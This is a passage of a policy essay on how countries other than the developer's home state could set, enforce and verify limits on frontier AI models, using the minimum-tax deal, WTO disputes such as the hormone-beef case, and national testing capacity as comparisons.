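Host states had no say in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A jailbreak report from a "trusted partner", which CNN learned was Amazon, prompted the order. Anthropic called the jailbreak method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The US Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, after working with the company for about two weeks.

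Other leaders could only ask for access. At the G7 summit in Evian that month, President Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist" (AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or companies access to advanced American models for cyberdefence. Macron also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Japan Today's *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

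That commercial argument gives host states some influence, but more over the supply of models than over their safety. A government that has just requested a model to protect its banks also can't easily threaten to keep it out. The threat is more believable before banks and hospitals depend on the model, because withdrawing it later could disrupt them.

### Market access as a lever

In November, Macron proposed making access to markets depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that put models on its market, and a foreign developer of a frontier model must appoint a representative in the EU. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making a separate version for Europe would cost more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect".

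Whether a European rule benefits people elsewhere probably depends on what it covers. A developer that trains one model for the whole world would find it expensive to train another for Europe, so a European rule about testing the model or protecting its weights could benefit everyone. Developers can much more easily set different release conditions in different places. In 2024, for example, Meta released versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU but let everyone else download them.

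Countries could also make access to their markets depend on what a developer does elsewhere. For instance, country B could admit a company's models only if the company isolated its most capable internal models during tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company makes a profit of $10 billion a year, including $2 billion in countries that impose the same conditions. It would accept safeguards costing $500 million, but would leave those markets rather than delay its releases worldwide at a cost of $3 billion. If more countries joined and the group accounted for $5 billion of the company's profit, it would accept the delay too. A large group of countries could therefore demand much more than one country could alone.

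Limiting access to foreign markets puts the least pressure on developers that earn little abroad. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that gives away its model weights can also reach foreign users without selling them anything.

The Paris Call would make a weak condition because its wording is so loose that even Google and Meta, which did not sign at the launch, could probably accept it without changing much. An enforceable condition would have to specify a test, a score and the safeguards required at that score.

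Small countries have less to bargain with. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed at the Bridgetown summit that a developer should have to pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A developer could give up a market of fewer than 300,000 people rather than accept that liability. Barbados would have a better chance of getting developers to accept it if many countries put the same liability clause in their public contracts.

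A host state must also expect retaliation from a powerful home state. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Such a threat can change an agreement, as happened recently in international tax policy.

### The global minimum tax and its American exemption

The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed on in 2021, is meant to stop governments from attracting large companies with very low taxes. It sets a minimum rate of 15% in each country where a large multinational operates. If the company pays less, governments can collect the difference:

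Top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − allowance for staff and equipment)

Suppose a company makes €100 million in a country where it pays an effective rate of 5%, and its allowance is €20 million. The top-up tax is 10% of €80 million, or €8 million. The low-tax country can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. If the low-tax country stays out, it therefore gives up revenue and the company still pays. By August 2026, more than 60 countries had implemented the tax, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

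The United States objected to other governments taxing its companies in this way. Republicans in Congress drafted a retaliatory tax, Section 899, against countries whose taxes they considered unfair. In June 2025 the US Treasury announced a deal in which its G7 allies would exempt American companies and the Treasury would ask Congress to drop Section 899 (Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Deal Kills ‘Revenge Tax’ That Spooked Wall Street* (2025)). CPA Practice Advisor (2025) reported that the G7 called the removal of Section 899 "crucial" to the understanding.

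In January 2026 all 147 members of the group that oversees the minimum tax accepted a version of this deal. The official reason was that American law already taxed domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026). Mondaq's *How Reforms To Global Minimum Tax Standards Could Impact Dealmaking* adds that members negotiated under the threat of American tariffs or taxes. Unlike the common standard, American law largely pools a company's foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another.

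The exemption removed the backstop for groups with an American parent, but each country can still charge those groups a top-up tax on profits made in its territory (EY, 2026). Critics quoted by RegFollower (2026) say the deal favours powerful multinationals and will cost governments billions. The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) describes the deal as a way to preserve the tax's aims while letting the tax coexist with the American system. The tax agreement survived, and non-American companies are still fully covered.

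A similar exemption would do more damage to an AI agreement. If other countries accepted that American oversight was good enough, they would give up their leverage over the home state of most leading developers. They would keep only the right to restrict models within their own borders, which they already have. Governments could make such an exemption harder to obtain by threats if they agreed beforehand on what a home state must do to qualify. It might, for example, have to restrict every model that completed the simulated network attack five times in ten.

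An AI backstop would also be more limited than the tax, because any government can collect €8 million but country B cannot carry out the safety work that a laboratory in country A has skipped. B and its partners could charge the developer whatever it had saved. If it had saved $200 million, a $200 million charge would remove its gain from A's leniency. The charge would discourage companies from moving to lax countries, but a developer could pay it and still release a dangerous model. Reciprocity in banking rules avoids this problem because the home regulator itself makes the bank hold more capital.

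### Stricter limits and trade law

Country B might also worry that a trade court would strike down its stricter limit. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health resembles the two-level design. Since 1995 it has required governments to base their rules on international standards where these exist. A rule that conforms to the standard is presumed lawful. A country may choose a higher "appropriate level of protection", but it must support the stricter rule with a risk assessment and restrict trade no more than necessary.

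The best-known test of this right concerned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU, then the European Community, had banned such imports since 1989. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, approved five of the six hormones by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges confirmed that the EU could aim for more protection than the international standard gave, and accepted that a government may rely on a respectable minority of scientists. But the EU's studies mostly showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general and did not examine the residues left in meat. One scientist estimated that perhaps one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating such beef. The judges did not think this was enough, partly because he had not studied the residues himself.

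The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef anyway. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year. The EU carried out more studies, which the two sides also disputed. Under a 2009 compromise, the EU let in more hormone-free beef and the United States gradually dropped the tariffs. The EU was rich enough to keep a limit it had failed to justify, but a poorer country that depended on exports might have given in.

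If the same rules applied to AI and the common target were five completions out of ten, B could keep its limit of two with evidence such as a study of its hospitals' old software. Where the science was incomplete, as it is for biological weapons, B could act provisionally while it looked for more evidence. Nobody could use these rules to challenge country A's limit of eight, because A's leniency would not block anyone's exports. Since trade law of this kind restrains only cautious countries, a common target could even reduce protection unless its text clearly stated that it was a minimum.

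The food agreement does not cover AI, however. The WTO's agreement on technical rules covers goods, so it would apply more clearly to a robot than to a chatbot. A model that runs in a foreign data centre is probably a service, and the WTO's services agreement requires a government to open its market only in the sectors it has listed. Many governments listed computer services in the 1990s, but lawyers could dispute whether those commitments cover frontier AI. The status of downloadable weights is even less clear.

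If they do, even a complete ban could break the rules. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2005 the appeal judges ruled that banning a service the United States had promised to admit amounted to a quota of zero. The United States could defend the ban as necessary to protect public morals, but it had not shown that the ban also applied to domestic companies offering remote bets on horse races. Antigua won the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States still did not open its market.

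B could make similar arguments about public order, health or security. These arguments would be stronger if B required the same test score from its own developers and all foreign ones, which is another use for a shared measurement. A ban on Chinese models alone would be harder to defend, except on security grounds. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so B probably has more reason to fear tariffs than a legal defeat.

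### Which countries could apply a limit

Many governments would find it hard to apply any limit they chose. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It counted how many had "relatively stable arrangements" for each of 22 tasks, including these:

| Task | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
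| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international work on standards and evaluation | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Collecting reports of incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |
| Overseeing data, supply chains and open-source AI | 5 |

Sixteen countries could write a standard, but only five had stable arrangements for controlling deployment. Fewer than 40% could reliably carry out red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Some governments may have secret abilities, and others may be less capable than they appear on paper. The sample included 13 high-income countries and only three from the two lowest income groups, so capacity is probably lower worldwide.

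Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle to running a test. A hundred attempts at the simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens each, would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. A poorer country would have more trouble hiring specialists, getting the confidential test software and persuading a foreign developer to switch off its safeguards for the test.

Such a country does not need to repeat every test. Its law could restrict any model that two named foreign institutes score at two or more. Many countries with small medicines regulators already rely on the World Health Organization's assessments when deciding which drugs to approve. Several governments could also run a regional testing institute together, as The Korea Times article suggests for "middle powers". For this to work, the institutes with the best access would have to share at least summaries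 of sensitive results, including those on biological weapons.

Some tests have to be done locally, because models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a UN scientific panel's brief that allAfrica describes. A laboratory in London may never notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a creole. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build the skills for such tests, and a UN-supported network already has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, WAM reported.

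### How others could check a declared limit

A government may announce a strict limit and then quietly make exceptions for a national company. The World Internet Conference suggests checking safety commitments at three levels: reviewing the commitments, verifying behaviour and verifying the technology.

Governments have so far assessed their own minimum tax laws. In September 2026 the countries that run the minimum tax system published a method for reviewing one another's laws instead, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). Countries with AI limits could also review one another's laws, and publish every decision on a model that crossed the target, including exemptions for government agencies. Reviewing these documents would expose weak laws, but regulators might still fail to enforce good ones, as often happens in aviation.

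Outside inspectors could check a developer's behaviour by posing as customers. Suppose country B allows only vetted users to have a model, and inspectors submit applications from people who should fail the vetting. If the developer wrongly accepts 5% of them, 60 applications would give a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. If it accepts 1%, the inspectors would need about 300 applications for the same chance. The results would also help replace the guesses about vetting in the harm estimates by Anterola and colleagues.

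Technical checks would have to confirm that the developer is selling the same model that the regulator tested. A developer could submit a weaker version for testing, or a country's testing institute could make too little effort to find out what a domestic company's model can do. A second institute could repeat the test, and the developer could give both institutes a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would change if anyone altered the model. Inspectors would still need access to the developer's computers to check that the model customers use has the same fingerprint. Open weights are much easier to check, because anyone can download and test them.

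Models used only inside a laboratory are the hardest to check. A foreign government cannot test them by posing as a customer, because they are not sold, and the laboratory's home country may refuse to let foreign inspectors in. The foreign government would then have to rely on whistleblowers, independent investigators whom the company admits, and indirect signs such as chip purchases.

The experience with American controls on chip exports to China suggests how well indirect signs reveal violations. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's computing capacity. One clue was a mismatch in public trade figures. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded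 only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI published its analysis of the mismatch in September 2026, when some of the servers could already have been running for more than two years.
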